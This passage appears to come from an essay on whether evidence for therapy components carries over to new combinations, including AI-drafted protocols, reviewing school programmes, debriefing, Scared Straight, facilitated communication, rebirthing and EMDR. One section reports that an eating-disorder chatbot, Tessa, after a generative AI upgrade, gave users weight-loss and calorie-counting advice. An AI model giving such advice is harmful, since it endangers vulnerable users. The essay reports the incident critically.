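2. The effects of components carry over to new combinations, doses, formats and clients.
3. So the programme as a whole is evidence-based.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. An AI assistant makes the argument easy to produce because it can attach a plausible citation to every component of a programme it has just put together.

The first premise is often weaker than it looks, because most trials test packages of techniques. "Trials support breathing exercises" may only mean that a package containing breathing exercises did better than a waiting list, and the exercises might have contributed nothing to that result.

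The second premise has to be partly true, or trials would be useless outside the room in which they took place. It fails as a general rule, and combinations show why. Let E(A) be the benefit of skills lessons alone and E(B) the benefit of retelling alone. The benefit of a programme with both is

E(A + B) = E(A) + E(B) + I

where I is the interaction, the amount by which each component changes the other's effect. Separate trials of A and B give no estimate of I. It could be positive, if pupils who can calm themselves find the retelling bearable. It could be negative, if they use the breathing to avoid the feelings that retelling is supposed to help them face. If each component alone is worth 0.3 SD and I is −0.5 SD, the combination is worth only 0.1 SD.

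Clients also differ in how they respond to the same component. *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* cites a study of the coping strategy "doing things that had worked in the past". The strategy helps on average, but it benefited 27% of participants, and 14% had worse mental health when they used it. If a programme moves to a population with more people like the 14%, it could lose its average benefit even though its content hasn't changed.

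### Two programmes that moved into the classroom

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) began as a treatment for adults who repeatedly harmed themselves. One part of it, group skills training, became a school curriculum called DBT STEPS-A, and WISE Teens is a shortened version of that curriculum. *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (Harvey, White and colleagues, 2023) tested WISE Teens among 1,071 Australian pupils with an average age of 13.5. Whole classes took part, whether or not the pupils had difficulties. The 563 pupils in the programme had eight weekly sessions of 50 to 60 minutes on mindfulness, emotion regulation, tolerating distress and getting on with other people. The other 508 had their usual health and physical education class.

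Immediately afterwards, the WISE Teens pupils were worse off than the comparison pupils by 0.22 SD on depressive symptoms and 0.28 SD on anxiety. Most differences had faded by the follow-up six months later, but the WISE Teens pupils still reported slightly poorer relationships with both parents. Those who practised the skills more at home tended to do better, perhaps because practice helps or because pupils who are doing well are more willing to practise.

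The Mental Elf's *Universal DBT intervention in schools*, an independent review, explains that this study could not be randomised because of the four schools' timetables, that one group was significantly older, and that nearly all the pupils lived in well-off areas. The Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *WISE Teens* (2024), a US government assessment, gave the study a low rating because Harvey and colleagues had not shown that the two groups were equivalent at the start. The harm is therefore uncertain, but the study still provides no evidence that DBT keeps its benefits as a short course for everyone.

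The MYRIAD trial is much stronger evidence. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, randomised UK secondary schools to add mindfulness lessons or continue their usual social and emotional teaching. The analysis covered 84 schools and 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13. After training, the pupils' own schoolteachers taught ten lessons adapted from mindfulness-based cognitive therapy.

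After a year, the two groups differed by 0.005 SD on risk of depression and by 0.02 SD on both wellbeing and social, emotional and behavioural functioning. The confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than about 0.07 SD in either direction. Poor delivery can't explain why the new protocol lacked the old one's benefits, since pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average and teachers covered 83% of the curriculum.

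Five of the 28 secondary outcomes were slightly worse in the mindfulness schools at one or both of the later measurements. Kuyken and colleagues made about 60 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce roughly three significant differences. They found six, all unfavourable to mindfulness. This suggests more than chance, but the outcomes overlap too much for the count to be conclusive.

In *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022) found that, among pupils already at high risk of mental health problems, those who had the lessons scored 1.4 points higher on the depression questionnaire just afterwards than similar pupils in the comparison schools. They consider a difference of this size, about 0.12 SD, too small to matter clinically, but still warn that the programme may be unsuitable for pupils with existing or emerging symptoms.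 Pupils whose mindfulness skills improved had better outcomes a year later, but the lessons did little to improve those skills, and pupils rarely practised at home. The original ingredient may therefore still work, but may not have reached most of the pupils in its new format.

Neither study can show which change caused the harm, because dose, format, clients and the people delivering the programme all changed at once. Both comparison groups also received real lessons, which is a harder test than a waiting list. But these programmes had advantages that most AI-assembled ones lack. A senior clinical psychologist checked the WISE Teens content, and the MYRIAD team had done pilot work and reviewed earlier trials, which looked promising. If the second premise did not hold for these programmes, a practitioner has little reason to rely on it for a draft that an AI produced in a minute.

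### Recombination that works, sometimes

The best case for recombining components is MATCH, a programme for children with anxiety, depression or conduct problems that was later extended to trauma. Its developers separated the procedures of established treatments and rewrote them as free-standing modules. Flowcharts show the therapist which module comes next and what to do if a problem interferes with treatment. For an anxious child, the core module is practice at facing feared situations. If the child is unwilling to practise, the therapist can use modules on praise and rewards, then return to the practice.

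Weisz, Chorpita and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Standard and Modular Designs for Psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 84 therapists in ten US organisations to use MATCH, three standard manuals or their usual methods. The therapists treated 174 children aged 7 to 13. The MATCH children improved faster than those in usual care (by 0.59 SD) and those treated with the standard manuals (by 0.71 SD). These figures compare rates of improvement, so they are not directly comparable with the classroom results. After treatment the MATCH children had an average of 1.23 diagnoses, against 1.86 in usual care. The standard manuals did no better than usual care, although their components, in their original form, had the better claim to be evidence-based.

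So the same components can work better in a new arrangement. But Weisz and colleagues learned this by running a trial, and later trials have been less favourable. Hukkelberg, Torsheim and colleagues (2024), in *The modular approach to therapy for youths*, randomised 121 Norwegian children and found no clear advantage over usual treatment. They cite another favourable US trial, and two trials, one from the US and one from New Zealand, that did not reproduce the 2012 advantage. MATCH drew its modules from tested protocols, and its therapists had written rules for choosing modules and weekly consultation. If its results still vary this much between settings, nobody should assume that a looser recombination will work.

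Cultural adaptation has a fairly good record. Moore and colleagues describe a group therapy for substance use that was adapted for Latino adolescents. Its effects were similar to the original's overall and stronger for those more committed to their Latino identity. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* (Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) reports growing evidence that adapted interventions do better than ones transferred unchanged, though some extensive adaptations have failed. This record counts against a rule of strict fidelity. A programme may follow its manual faithfully and still fail to achieve the manual's aims if its examples mean nothing to its clients.

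### Finding out which parts matter

Researchers can test a component directly with a dismantling trial, in which some clients get the full treatment and others get it with that component removed. In 1996 the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues ran such a trial of cognitive therapy for depression, and found that its behavioural part alone, which gets clients to be more active, worked about as well as the whole. If clients do about as well without a component, it may be dispensable, provided the trial was large enough to detect a difference.

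A factorial trial tests several components at once. With two components there are four groups: both, only the first, only the second, and neither. This design estimates the average effect of each component efficiently, because every client contributes to both estimates. By the same formula as for the grief group trial, detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 350 clients in total, before allowing for clustering. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 SD takes about 1,400, because the interaction is the difference between two differences, each estimated from half the sample. The number of groups also doubles with each added component, so a full test of ten components would need 1,024 versions of the programme. Researchers can test only a selected fraction of the versions if they assume that some interactions are negligible, but most of the combinations an assistant could propose will never be tested.

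Component trials also guard against what psychologists call the purple hat problem. In 2003 Gerald Rosen and Gerald Davison imagined a therapist who treats phobias with ordinary exposure but has clients wear a purple hat. The clients improve, a trial confirms it, and Purple Hat Therapy becomes an evidence-based treatment, even though the hat adds nothing. Critics have made the same complaint about the eye movements in EMDR, a trauma therapy in which clients recall a memory while following the therapist's moving finger. Defenders of EMDR dispute this.

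Here, a part that does nothing gets credit for the results of the whole package. Suppose the rehabilitation worker adds the card game about relapse to a tested relapse-prevention course, and clients do as well as before. The game may be a purple hat. It could be harmless and even make the course more enjoyable, but it takes up session time, and a colleague who hears that "the card game works" may copy the game and leave out the course. Assistants can easily supply such additions, so practitioners who want to know what an addition contributes need to compare the course with and without it.

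### The grief group, component by component

The skills lessons in the second and third meetings closely resemble WISE Teens, which also taught emotion regulation to pupils of about this age, in eight weekly sessions of similar length. This resemblance counts against the draft, since those pupils did no better and possibly worse. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a group of ten bereaved pupils, unlike a whole class, has a particular reason to want the skills.

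Retelling has its best support in prolonged exposure, where one client with post-traumatic stress disorder goes over their own memory repeatedly with a trained therapist. In the draft, up to ten pupils share three fifty-minute meetings. Even if a group of ten spent every minute on retelling, each pupil would have 15 minutes to tell their own story and would spend the other 135 listening to other people's. That is far less of the supposedly active ingredient than prolonged exposure provides. Most of the pupils presumably don't have post-traumatic stress disorder either. Going over a recent death as a group is closer to debriefing, which has occasionally caused harm.

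Peer sharing changes the effects of the other components. A pupil who saw nothing may learn distressing details from one who did, and a quiet pupil may conclude from the others' reactions that it is wrong to be calm. Teenagers in groups can also make one another worse, so this component needs its own evidence. The final meetings, on memories and saying goodbye, probably carry the least risk. But pupils would reach them after three weeks of retelling, and a trial of a remembrance group without the retelling would not test the meetings under those conditions.

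FRAME is little help with this draft because it records departures from a tested protocol, and there is none here. Even if the counsellor followed all eight agendas to the minute, fidelity to an untested draft would not link the delivered therapy to evidence that it works.

### Tessa: a tested text and an untested program

Tessa, the eating disorders association's chatbot, did have tested content. It delivered a programme called Body Positive, eight ten-minute conversations distilled from an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* reports that Body Positive reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women with an average age of 21. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022) describes how developers write such a chatbot's conversations by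 hand, including the replies to what users type, and refine them over time.

In 2023 it emerged that the company running Tessa had added a feature to its software that answered questions with generative AI. Tessa's name, purpose and host organisation stayed the same, but users could now receive text that no psychologist had written and no trial had included. Besides the weight-loss advice, Lloyd mentions reports of advice on counting calories, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

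Randomised trials validated Tessa's scripted conversations, but the upgrade replaced part of what users read, so the harmful advice is no evidence against the original programme. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary, overstates what the trials covered when it says that an eating-disorder chatbot suspended in 2023, evidently Tessa, failed despite validation in randomised trials.

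The scripted approach also had weaknesses. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes an exchange in which a user told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The article also says that Tessa's developers had described it as rule-based although it included a proprietary AI algorithm. Researchers and operators need to agree on what a program contains before they can establish which version the trial tested.

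### When the original evidence no longer applies

A practitioner can ask five questions about any changed therapy. The questions draw on FRAME and ADAPT, but are stricter than ADAPT because ADAPT relies on a team's judgement and a practitioner working alone has no team. Nobody has measured how well the answers predict which adaptations succeed.

1. **Is it a version of one protocol that researchers have tested as a whole?** A programme assembled from parts of several is new, however good the parts.
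2. **Does every core component still do its job at close to the tested dose?** If someone has cut or replaced a component and nobody knows whether it was core, the answer is no.
3. **Do the clients, the format and the people delivering it still match on whatever the therapy depends on?** Moving from individual sessions to a group, from people who sought help to everyone in a class, or from therapists to teachers is a large change. New names and local examples are usually a small one.
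4. **Is everything added unlikely to hurt clients, and brief enough to leave the core components their time?**
5. **Will clients receive the text that someone checked?** Software that composes its own replies fails here unless researchers have tested it in that form.

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the original trials still apply, and the practitioner should track outcomes as usual. If any answer is no, the practitioner should treat the programme as untested. The Spanish translation of a breathing exercise passes if the translation is accurate. The six-session depression programme almost certainly fails the second question, and the upgraded Tessa fails the fifth. MATCH would have failed the first when its developers finished it, but there is now evidence for MATCH itself.

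The counsellor's draft also fails the first question, so the trials of its components can't show that it works. The counsellor can still use those trials to choose what to test, and any harms reported in them remain relevant. Evidence of harm should carry over to a new version more readily than evidence of benefit, because ignoring a warning usually does a client more harm than taking a needless precaution.

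## Therapies that spread before they were tested

A company must convince a regulator that a new drug works and is reasonably safe before selling it. Lilienfeld points out that psychology has no such regulator, so the profession has to notice for itself when a therapy does harm. It has often been slow to do so. Long before an AI assistant could draft a protocol, therapists, teachers and officials adopted new interventions because the ideas sounded right and the first reports were good. Some of those interventions hurt people, and at least one turned out to work.

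### Debriefing after trauma

In the First World War, commanders gathered their soldiers after a battle to discuss what had happened, hoping to keep up morale. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) traces modern psychological debriefing to this practice. In the early 1980s Jeffrey Mitchell, an American psychologist and former firefighter, turned it into a protocol for emergency crews called critical incident stress debriefing. The group meets once for one to three hours, usually one to three days after the event. The leaders take it through seven phases: an introduction, the facts, each person's thoughts, their emotional reactions, reassurance that such reactions are normal, plans for the coming weeks, and a closing.

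Debriefing met a real need. In *History of CISM*, an account of a debriefing team in Utah, retired fire chief Rynders recalls that emergency workers used to deal with stress by ignoring it, medicating themselves or quitting. Many clinicians also believed that talking about a bad experience helps and that shutting it out does harm. If one early session could prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), it would be worth even a very high price.

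Within about fifteen years, debriefing had spread far beyond emergency crews. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) lists its use with train drivers, jurors, burns patients, medical students whose patients had died, and children in schools where something terrible had happened. Debriefing became compulsory for some bank employees in the UK and Australia and in some UK police forces. Employers also hoped it would protect them from lawsuits.

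Two randomised trials with long follow-ups did most to change experts' minds. *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997) assigned 133 adults with burns to a debriefing, alone or as a couple, or to no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others.

The other trial took place in an Oxford hospital, with 106 people injured in road accidents. The debriefing group had a session of about an hour soon after admission. *Should we debrief and counsel people who have had psychological shock?* (Del Mar, 2002) gives the scores for the 61 patients whom the researchers could still reach after three years. On a scale of intrusive memories and avoidance, the debriefed patients went from 15 to 16, while the others improved from 16 to 13. *Psychological debriefing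 for road traffic accident victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) also reports more travel anxiety, more pain and worse general functioning in the debriefed group. Among patients who began with severe symptoms, those who were debriefed stayed ill while the others recovered. That last finding is the most worrying, but the statistics that Rose and colleagues quote for it imply a subgroup of only about 16 people.

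Chance also left the groups in both trials unevenly matched. The debriefed burns patients had worse burns and more distress at the start, and the debriefed accident victims had spent a median of eight days in hospital, compared with four for those who were not debriefed. Experts still disagree about how much of the harm these differences explain. Rose and colleagues report that adjusting for initial distress made no difference to the burns result. Stileman and Jones cite two reviews in which adjusting for severity of injury eliminated the harm in the burns trial and left it only marginally significant in the road accident trial. Both accounts could be correct, because patients with worse injuries are not always more distressed.

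The evidence that debriefing fails to help is much firmer than the evidence that it harms. In a Cochrane systematic review, Rose and colleagues found 15 randomised trials. Debriefing produced no significant benefit over no treatment at any follow-up. Between 6 and 13 months, debriefed people had slightly worse trauma symptoms, by 0.26 SD, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

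They suggest several ways a single session could do harm. Exposure therapy brings a memory back repeatedly until the distress fades, whereas a single session may bring back the distress and end before it fades. Being told which symptoms to expect may encourage people to develop them. And for some people, trying not to think about an event may be a good way to cope.

Defenders of the Mitchell model reply that these trials did not test it as designed. Mitchell intended the protocol for crews who already knew one another, and the trials used it on individual patients, sometimes for under an hour and with poorly trained leaders. This criticism is fair, and Rose and colleagues acknowledged that they could not judge group debriefing. But trials of group debriefing have not supported the model either. In one, researchers assigned 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission, by group, to debriefing,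 stress education or nothing, and found no differences. *Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries* describes a randomised trial of Mitchell's group model by Tuckey and Scott, who also found no difference in trauma symptoms. Stileman and Jones pooled studies of debriefing after trauma at work, including some with weaker designs that might be expected to exaggerate its benefits, and found no consistent benefit.

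Rose and colleagues found only one trial of timing, in which people debriefed within ten hours did far better than those who waited more than two days. That is evidence against another suggestion, that leaders start too soon. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either schedule was better than no debriefing.

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, now tells services not to offer debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. Some organisations stopped offering it, but others continued, in some cases under a new name such as "Powerful Event Group Support".

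The retelling meetings in the school counsellor's draft resemble debriefing, and the draft doesn't first check who is in difficulty. Two differences from debriefing are in its favour. The three weekly meetings allow some time for distress to fade, and the draft teaches calming skills first. No trial has tested either difference. Rose and colleagues excluded children from their review and knew of no randomised trials of school programmes after a classmate's suicide. The most recent assessment they could find, a 1996 case study of one such programme, reported negative effects.

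### Groups for teenagers at risk of offending

Group programmes for delinquent teenagers may encourage the behaviour they are meant to reduce. They seem sensible because one leader can see eight young people in the time it takes to see one, and because teenagers listen to one another more than to adults. But if a boy describes a theft and the others laugh, the group has rewarded him for it, whatever the leader says next. The psychologist Thomas Dishion and colleagues called this "deviancy training".

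*When interventions harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) argued from two controlled studies that such groups can leave young people worse off. The older study began in Massachusetts in 1939, when researchers paired similar boys and gave one of each pair years of counselling, tutoring and other help. Joan McCord traced them about thirty years later. The men who had received help had done worse on several measures, including alcoholism, serious mental illness and early death, and the harm was concentrated among those the project had sent to summer camp more than once. About two-thirds of the men McCord asked said the programme had helped them.

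The newer study placed high-risk young people in cognitive-behavioural groups, which taught skills such as self-control. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found that these groups contributed to increases in smoking and teacher-reported delinquency over the next three years.

It is less clear who is most at risk. The 1999 article says that high-risk youth are especially vulnerable to being grouped together, but Poulin and colleagues found the largest effect among participants who started with low delinquency. Perhaps beginners have more to learn from the group than experienced offenders do, but then it would be odd to call the highest-risk members the most vulnerable. A programme leader deciding whom to exclude would get different advice from the two papers.

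A 2005 meta-analysis of treatments for antisocial youth found little sign that groups made them worse, and concluded that researchers had probably overstated the danger. Observers in after-school programmes did see deviancy training, more often when the activity had little structure. Peer harm probably does occur in some groups, and a tight agenda and an alert leader probably reduce it. None of these studies tested whether grieving pupils deepen one another's distress, so the counsellor has a reason to watch for it but no estimate of how likely it is.

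Scared Straight programmes took teenagers to visit a prison, where inmates told them, often by shouting, what life inside was like. The programmes began in New Jersey in the 1970s, and a nationally broadcast documentary made them famous in 1979. They were cheap, looked tough, and were easy for politicians to explain. In 1982 the criminologist James Finckenauer published a trial of the New Jersey programme. Within six months, 41% of the teenagers who visited the prison had offended again, compared with 11% of those who did not visit.

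In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) combined nine US experiments with 946 young people and found that the prison visits did more harm than doing nothing. Leaving out the two weakest studies, Petrosino and colleagues (2022) put the odds ratio for offending at 1.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.58. If 30% of similar teenagers would have offended without a visit, that ratio means about 42% would offend after one, or one extra offender for every eight visitors. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 32% to 53%.

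The direction of the effect is clearer than its cause. MMU PERU's evidence summary, *Scared Straight programmes*, notes that the last trial dates from 1983 and that nobody knows how the visits increase crime. Deviancy training on the bus is one possibility. Some teenagers may also have admired the inmates, or wanted to prove they weren't scared. Even so, a programme with this record would need new evidence before anyone ran it again. The 2013 abstract of the Cochrane review notes that such programmes were still in use, three decades after Finckenauer's trial.

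### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, an assistant called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person with autism or another severe disability while the person types. The method promised parents a first conversation with a child who had never spoken. The theory was that many such people understand language well and lack only the control of movement to show it. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University, brought it to the US. After he described it in an influential article in 1990, schools and disability services trained thousands of facilitators.

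Children whom doctors had judged severely intellectually disabled appeared to type essays, jokes and poems. Facilitators understandably believed in the method, because they could feel the child's hand move and did not feel themselves moving it.

Asking a question whose answer the facilitator doesn't know is enough to test who is writing. In 1993 researchers published such a test from a New York State centre for people with developmental disabilities, where staff already used the method. They showed pictures of everyday objects to 12 residents and, separately, to their facilitators. Sometimes both saw the same picture, sometimes only the resident saw one, and sometimes they saw different ones. The typed answers were right only when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed answer was sometimes the name of the facilitator's object. The facilitators had been writing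 the messages without knowing it, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board.

Many other teams got the same result. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for an international society that promotes communication aids, found that the facilitators wrote the messages. Hemsley and Bryant (2018), in *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence*, found no study in which the disabled person wrote the messages, and counted warnings from at least 19 professional bodies.

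Facilitated communication wasted lessons, and according to Lilienfeld, its messages led to at least five dozen accusations of sexual abuse against parents, most of which were never corroborated. He adds that it isn't known whether the method produces more false accusations than other suggestive ways of questioning children. A child whose facilitator speaks for them may also go without a communication aid they could learn to use themselves.

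The method survived after 1993. In its best-known relatives, the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate, the assistant usually holds up a board of letters and the person points to them. Nobody touches the person's hand, which removes the most obvious source of influence, but the assistant can still move the board or give a cue at the right moment. *Systematic Reviews*, a list that critics of these methods maintain, cites a review of the rapid prompting method that found no study good enough to include. The same critics complain in *Controlled Studies* that supporters call the old tests outdated and refuse to take part in new ones.

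Supporters do have some evidence. In 2020 the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and colleagues tracked the eyes of nine autistic people using a letterboard and found that they usually looked at a letter before pointing to it. The researchers took this as a sign that the users were choosing the letters themselves. But the assistant knew the questions and held the board, so the study could not rule out cueing. A picture test of the 1993 kind would have quickly settled the question. In 2024 *The Telepathy Tapes*, a very popular podcast, presented non-speaking children who could apparently spell out what their mothers were thinking, which is also what one would expect if the mothers were doing the spelling.

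### Holding and rebirthing

Some attachment therapists believed that adopted and fostered children carry a buried rage at losing their first parents and cannot love anyone until it comes out. In holding therapy, adults restrain the child, sometimes for hours, and insist on eye contact. Some therapists added rebirthing, in which the child fights their way out of a wrapping that represents the womb.

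The theory took its name from attachment research, a respectable field which shows that early separation can do lasting damage, but nothing in that research supports restraint. The therapy appealed to desperate adoptive parents. Their children could be violent or cold towards them, ordinary services had often failed, and holding therapists offered an explanation. Holding therapy spread from the 1970s through clinics, books and parents' networks, and Evergreen, Colorado, was one of its centres. Therapists could dismiss every sign of distress because they interpreted a child's screams as a release of rage.

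In April 2000 Candace Newmaker's adoptive mother took the ten-year-old to Evergreen for two weeks of treatment. Two therapists and their assistants wrapped her in a sheet, put pillows around her and pushed against her with their weight, telling her to fight her way out. She told them repeatedly that she couldn't breathe. They took this for resistance and went on for over an hour, and she suffocated. The therapists had filmed the session, and in 2001 a court sentenced each of them to 16 years in prison.

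Lilienfeld notes that nobody had done a randomised trial of any attachment therapy of this kind, so there was never good evidence of a benefit to weigh against the danger. It would be unethical to run such a trial. Colorado banned rebirthing in 2001. The American Psychiatric Association stated in 2002 that no scientific evidence supported coercive holding. In 2006 a task force of the American Professional Society on the Abuse of Children advised therapists not to use coercive restraint or rebirthing, and told child welfare workers to treat such methods as suspected abuse. The task force still had to say this six years after Newmaker's death, which suggests that therapists had not fully abandoned these methods.

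Parents and therapists could have stopped this without a trial. The risk of smothering a child under several adults is obvious, but people overlooked it because they believed the theory. An AI-drafted protocol is unlikely to contain anything so crude, but it may well contain an instruction for the leader to expect distress and carry on. The practitioner should ask what result would be a reason to stop.

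### EMDR

Eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR) began in 1987, when Francine Shapiro, then a psychology student in California, was walking in a park and noticed that some upsetting thoughts had lost their force. She thought her eyes had been moving rapidly from side to side, so she tried doing this on purpose, and then tried it with other people. In 1989 she published a controlled study of 22 people with traumatic memories and reported that a single session had almost eliminated their distress. She had treated all of them herself and knew which treatment each had received.

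By the late 1990s, tens of thousands of clinicians had trained in EMDR, and a sceptic had good reason to expect it to turn out like debriefing. The first evidence had come from one enthusiastic inventor, and training had spread faster than research. The explanation was, if anything, less plausible than Mitchell's, because it is easier to believe that talking helps after a disaster than that following a finger with one's eyes does.

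But when independent researchers tested EMDR, patients who received it improved more than those on waiting lists, and about as much as those given the exposure-based therapies that psychologists already trusted. NICE recommended EMDR for PTSD in 2005, and the World Health Organization did so in 2013. The American Psychological Association was more cautious in 2017, recommending EMDR conditionally and prolonged exposure strongly.

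Trials have not settled whether the eye movements in EMDR add anything to the therapy. Recalling the memory is a form of exposure and might account for the whole benefit. Paul Davidson and Kevin Parker pooled 34 studies in 2001 and found that EMDR worked as well without the eye movements as with them. In 2013 Christopher Lee and Pim Cuijpers pooled 26 studies and found that the movements did add something. The usual explanation for an added effect is that following a finger uses some of the working memory a person needs to picture the scene, so the memory becomes less vivid. If that is right, other distracting tasks should work equally well, and in laboratory studies several of them do. Whether the eye movements help matters to anyone who wants to simplify the therapy or build a new one from its parts.

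EMDR also contrasts with debriefing as early help after a trauma. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* describes a review of 61 studies in which early interventions given without first screening people for symptoms did no better than usual care. Among people who already had symptoms, EMDR showed some preliminary benefit. Debriefing may therefore have failed partly because it treated everyone at the scene, most of whom would have recovered on their own.

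### Lists of harmful therapies

In 2007 Lilienfeld tried to list the therapies that psychologists should worry about. A therapy qualified only if it had caused lasting harm to clients or people around them, and if independent teams had also found that harm. He classed ten therapies as probably harming some people and two as possibly doing so.

| Strength of evidence | Therapies on the list |
|---|---|
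| Probably harmful for some people | Critical incident stress debriefing; Scared Straight; facilitated communication; attachment therapies such as rebirthing; recovered-memory techniques; therapy that looks for hidden personalities; grief counselling for normal bereavement; expressive-experiential therapies; boot camps for conduct disorder; the DARE drug education programme |
| Possibly harmful for some people | Peer groups for conduct disorder; relaxation for people prone to panic |

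EMDR is not on Lilienfeld's list, but several items close to the counsellor's draft are, including debriefing and grief counselling. Even the breathing exercise could set off panic in a pupil prone to it. The list names harms to particular kinds of people, though, so a therapy that appears on it isn't necessarily harmful in every use. A therapy's absence from the list is even weaker evidence that it is safe. Lilienfeld warns that a therapy may be missing because nobody has studied it properly, and nobody has studied a protocol that an AI assistant has just written.

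The entry on grief counselling shows how weak some of the evidence was. Lilienfeld relied on a meta-analysis of 23 randomised trials, which found a small average benefit of 0.13 SD and also reported that 38% of clients would have done better with no treatment. The 38% figure became well known, but later in 2007 the psychologists Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced it to a calculation in an unpublished student dissertation and found no sound statistical basis for it. The small average benefit is a weak reason to run a counselling group, but it doesn't prove that counselling is dangerous.

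In *Potentially harmful therapies*, Williams, Botanov and colleagues re-examined the statistics behind the whole list. They checked whether researchers had reported their results correctly and whether the studies were large enough to detect the effects they claimed. They also checked whether suspiciously many studies had found significant results. If ten studies each have a 30% chance of reaching significance, about three should do so, and nine would suggest that researchers had left failures unpublished or tried several analyses until one worked. They also compared how well the data fitted harm, no effect and benefit.

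They found evidence of harm for some of the therapies, but most of their measures were ambiguous. Williams told the University of Kansas (2021) that a therapy on the list might even help people, which would also be worth knowing. The ambiguity is unsurprising, since the burns trial, one of the better studies behind the list, had 133 patients and unequal groups. Few researchers will run a larger trial of a therapy they suspect is harmful, so early evidence of harm tends to stay weak. Checking p-values is also of little use for rebirthing, where the evidence of harm is a child's death, or for facilitated communication, where it is a false accusation.

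An ambiguous result should therefore change how people describe these therapies more than whether they use them. A practitioner who tells a client that debriefing "causes PTSD" is overstating the evidence, but it is reasonable not to offer debriefing, because there is so little evidence that it helps.

### What the histories have in common

The people behind these therapies were mostly sincere. Mitchell had seen how emergency work affected crews, and many facilitators were devastated to learn that they had been doing the typing themselves. Clients were often satisfied too, but that is weak evidence that a therapy works, because people tend to credit a treatment for any recovery that follows it. Stileman and Jones describe a review of early interventions for workers exposed to trauma in which 12 studies found no change in symptoms, yet participants in half of those studies rated the sessions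 helpful.

Training also gave people a stake in the therapies. Someone who has paid for a course and treated a hundred clients will find it hard to accept that the method does nothing. So will organisations that have written a therapy into their procedures and institutes that sell the courses.

It is tempting to add that the research always came too late, but the dates are more varied than that.

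| Intervention | Began to spread | First strong test | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debriefing | 1983 | 1996–97 | Guidelines advise against it; some organisations still run it |
| Scared Straight | 1970s | 1982 | Still in use in 2013 |
| Facilitated communication | 1990 in the US | Early 1990s | Survives, mainly in letterboard methods |
| Holding and rebirthing | 1970s | None | Legal bans and professional warnings after 2000 |
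| EMDR | 1989 | Mid-1990s onwards | Guidelines recommend it |

Debriefing had been spreading for well over a decade before its critics caught up. Facilitated communication had been spreading in the US for two or three years when good tests arrived, and schools were still training staff in it. That was too late for many of the people involved. A clear negative result stops a therapy most easily before people's jobs, budgets or hopes depend on it, so whether testing comes before spread may matter more than how many years separate them.

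Four failures and one success cannot show how likely a new therapy is to help or harm. These cases are famous because they went badly or caused controversy, and nobody keeps a register of the new worksheets and group programmes that did a little good, or none, and dropped out of use. The share of new therapies that do harm could be much smaller than these cases suggest.

A ban on unproven therapies would be a mistake, because it would have stopped EMDR, which works. Experts also can't reliably tell which therapies will work by reading their protocols. In 1990, a panel choosing between debriefing and EMDR on plausibility alone would probably have chosen debriefing.

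Yet EMDR is a weak argument for letting new therapies spread freely. If Shapiro had trained only clinicians willing to take part in trials until the results were in, clients with PTSD would have waited some years for a therapy that works about as well as the exposure treatments already available to them. If Mitchell had done the same, banks and police forces would never have made debriefing compulsory. Waiting does little harm when a tested alternative exists, and much more when a client has no other option. The counsellor's pupils do have another option, plain support, which the colleague at the neighbouring school could offer without a copy of the draft.

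## How well language models design therapies and predict their effects

Researchers have mostly tested AI-written treatment plans by showing them to experts. This is quick and inexpensive, but it is weak evidence that a plan works, since many clinicians once found debriefing convincing and it turned out not to help. A good score means that a plan looks right to experts. It may also mean that the plan would help clients, but that has to be tested separately.

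### Agreement with therapists

One way to grade a plan is to compare it with what a therapist did. Inoue, Sawamura and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Occupational Therapy*, took five published case reports of Japanese stroke patients who were also depressed or unmotivated. They gave GPT-4 each patient's background and first assessment and asked it for a programme of occupational therapy, which helps people regain everyday skills such as dressing. Five experienced occupational therapists then scored how closely each programme matched the published one, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 4 (complete agreement).

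None of the 25 scores was above 2, and the average was 1.28. The therapists found that GPT-4's programmes were general, had little connection to the patient's own life, and included no new or highly specialised treatments. The published programme for a woman in her seventies relied on MOMO, an arm support that attaches to a desk, but GPT-4 never proposed it.

These scores are weaker evidence against GPT-4 than they look. A second therapist with the same notes might not have thought of MOMO either, but Inoue and colleagues didn't test this. The therapists who wrote the case reports had treated the patients, while GPT-4 had only a written summary. Most importantly, a programme can differ from the published one and help just as much.

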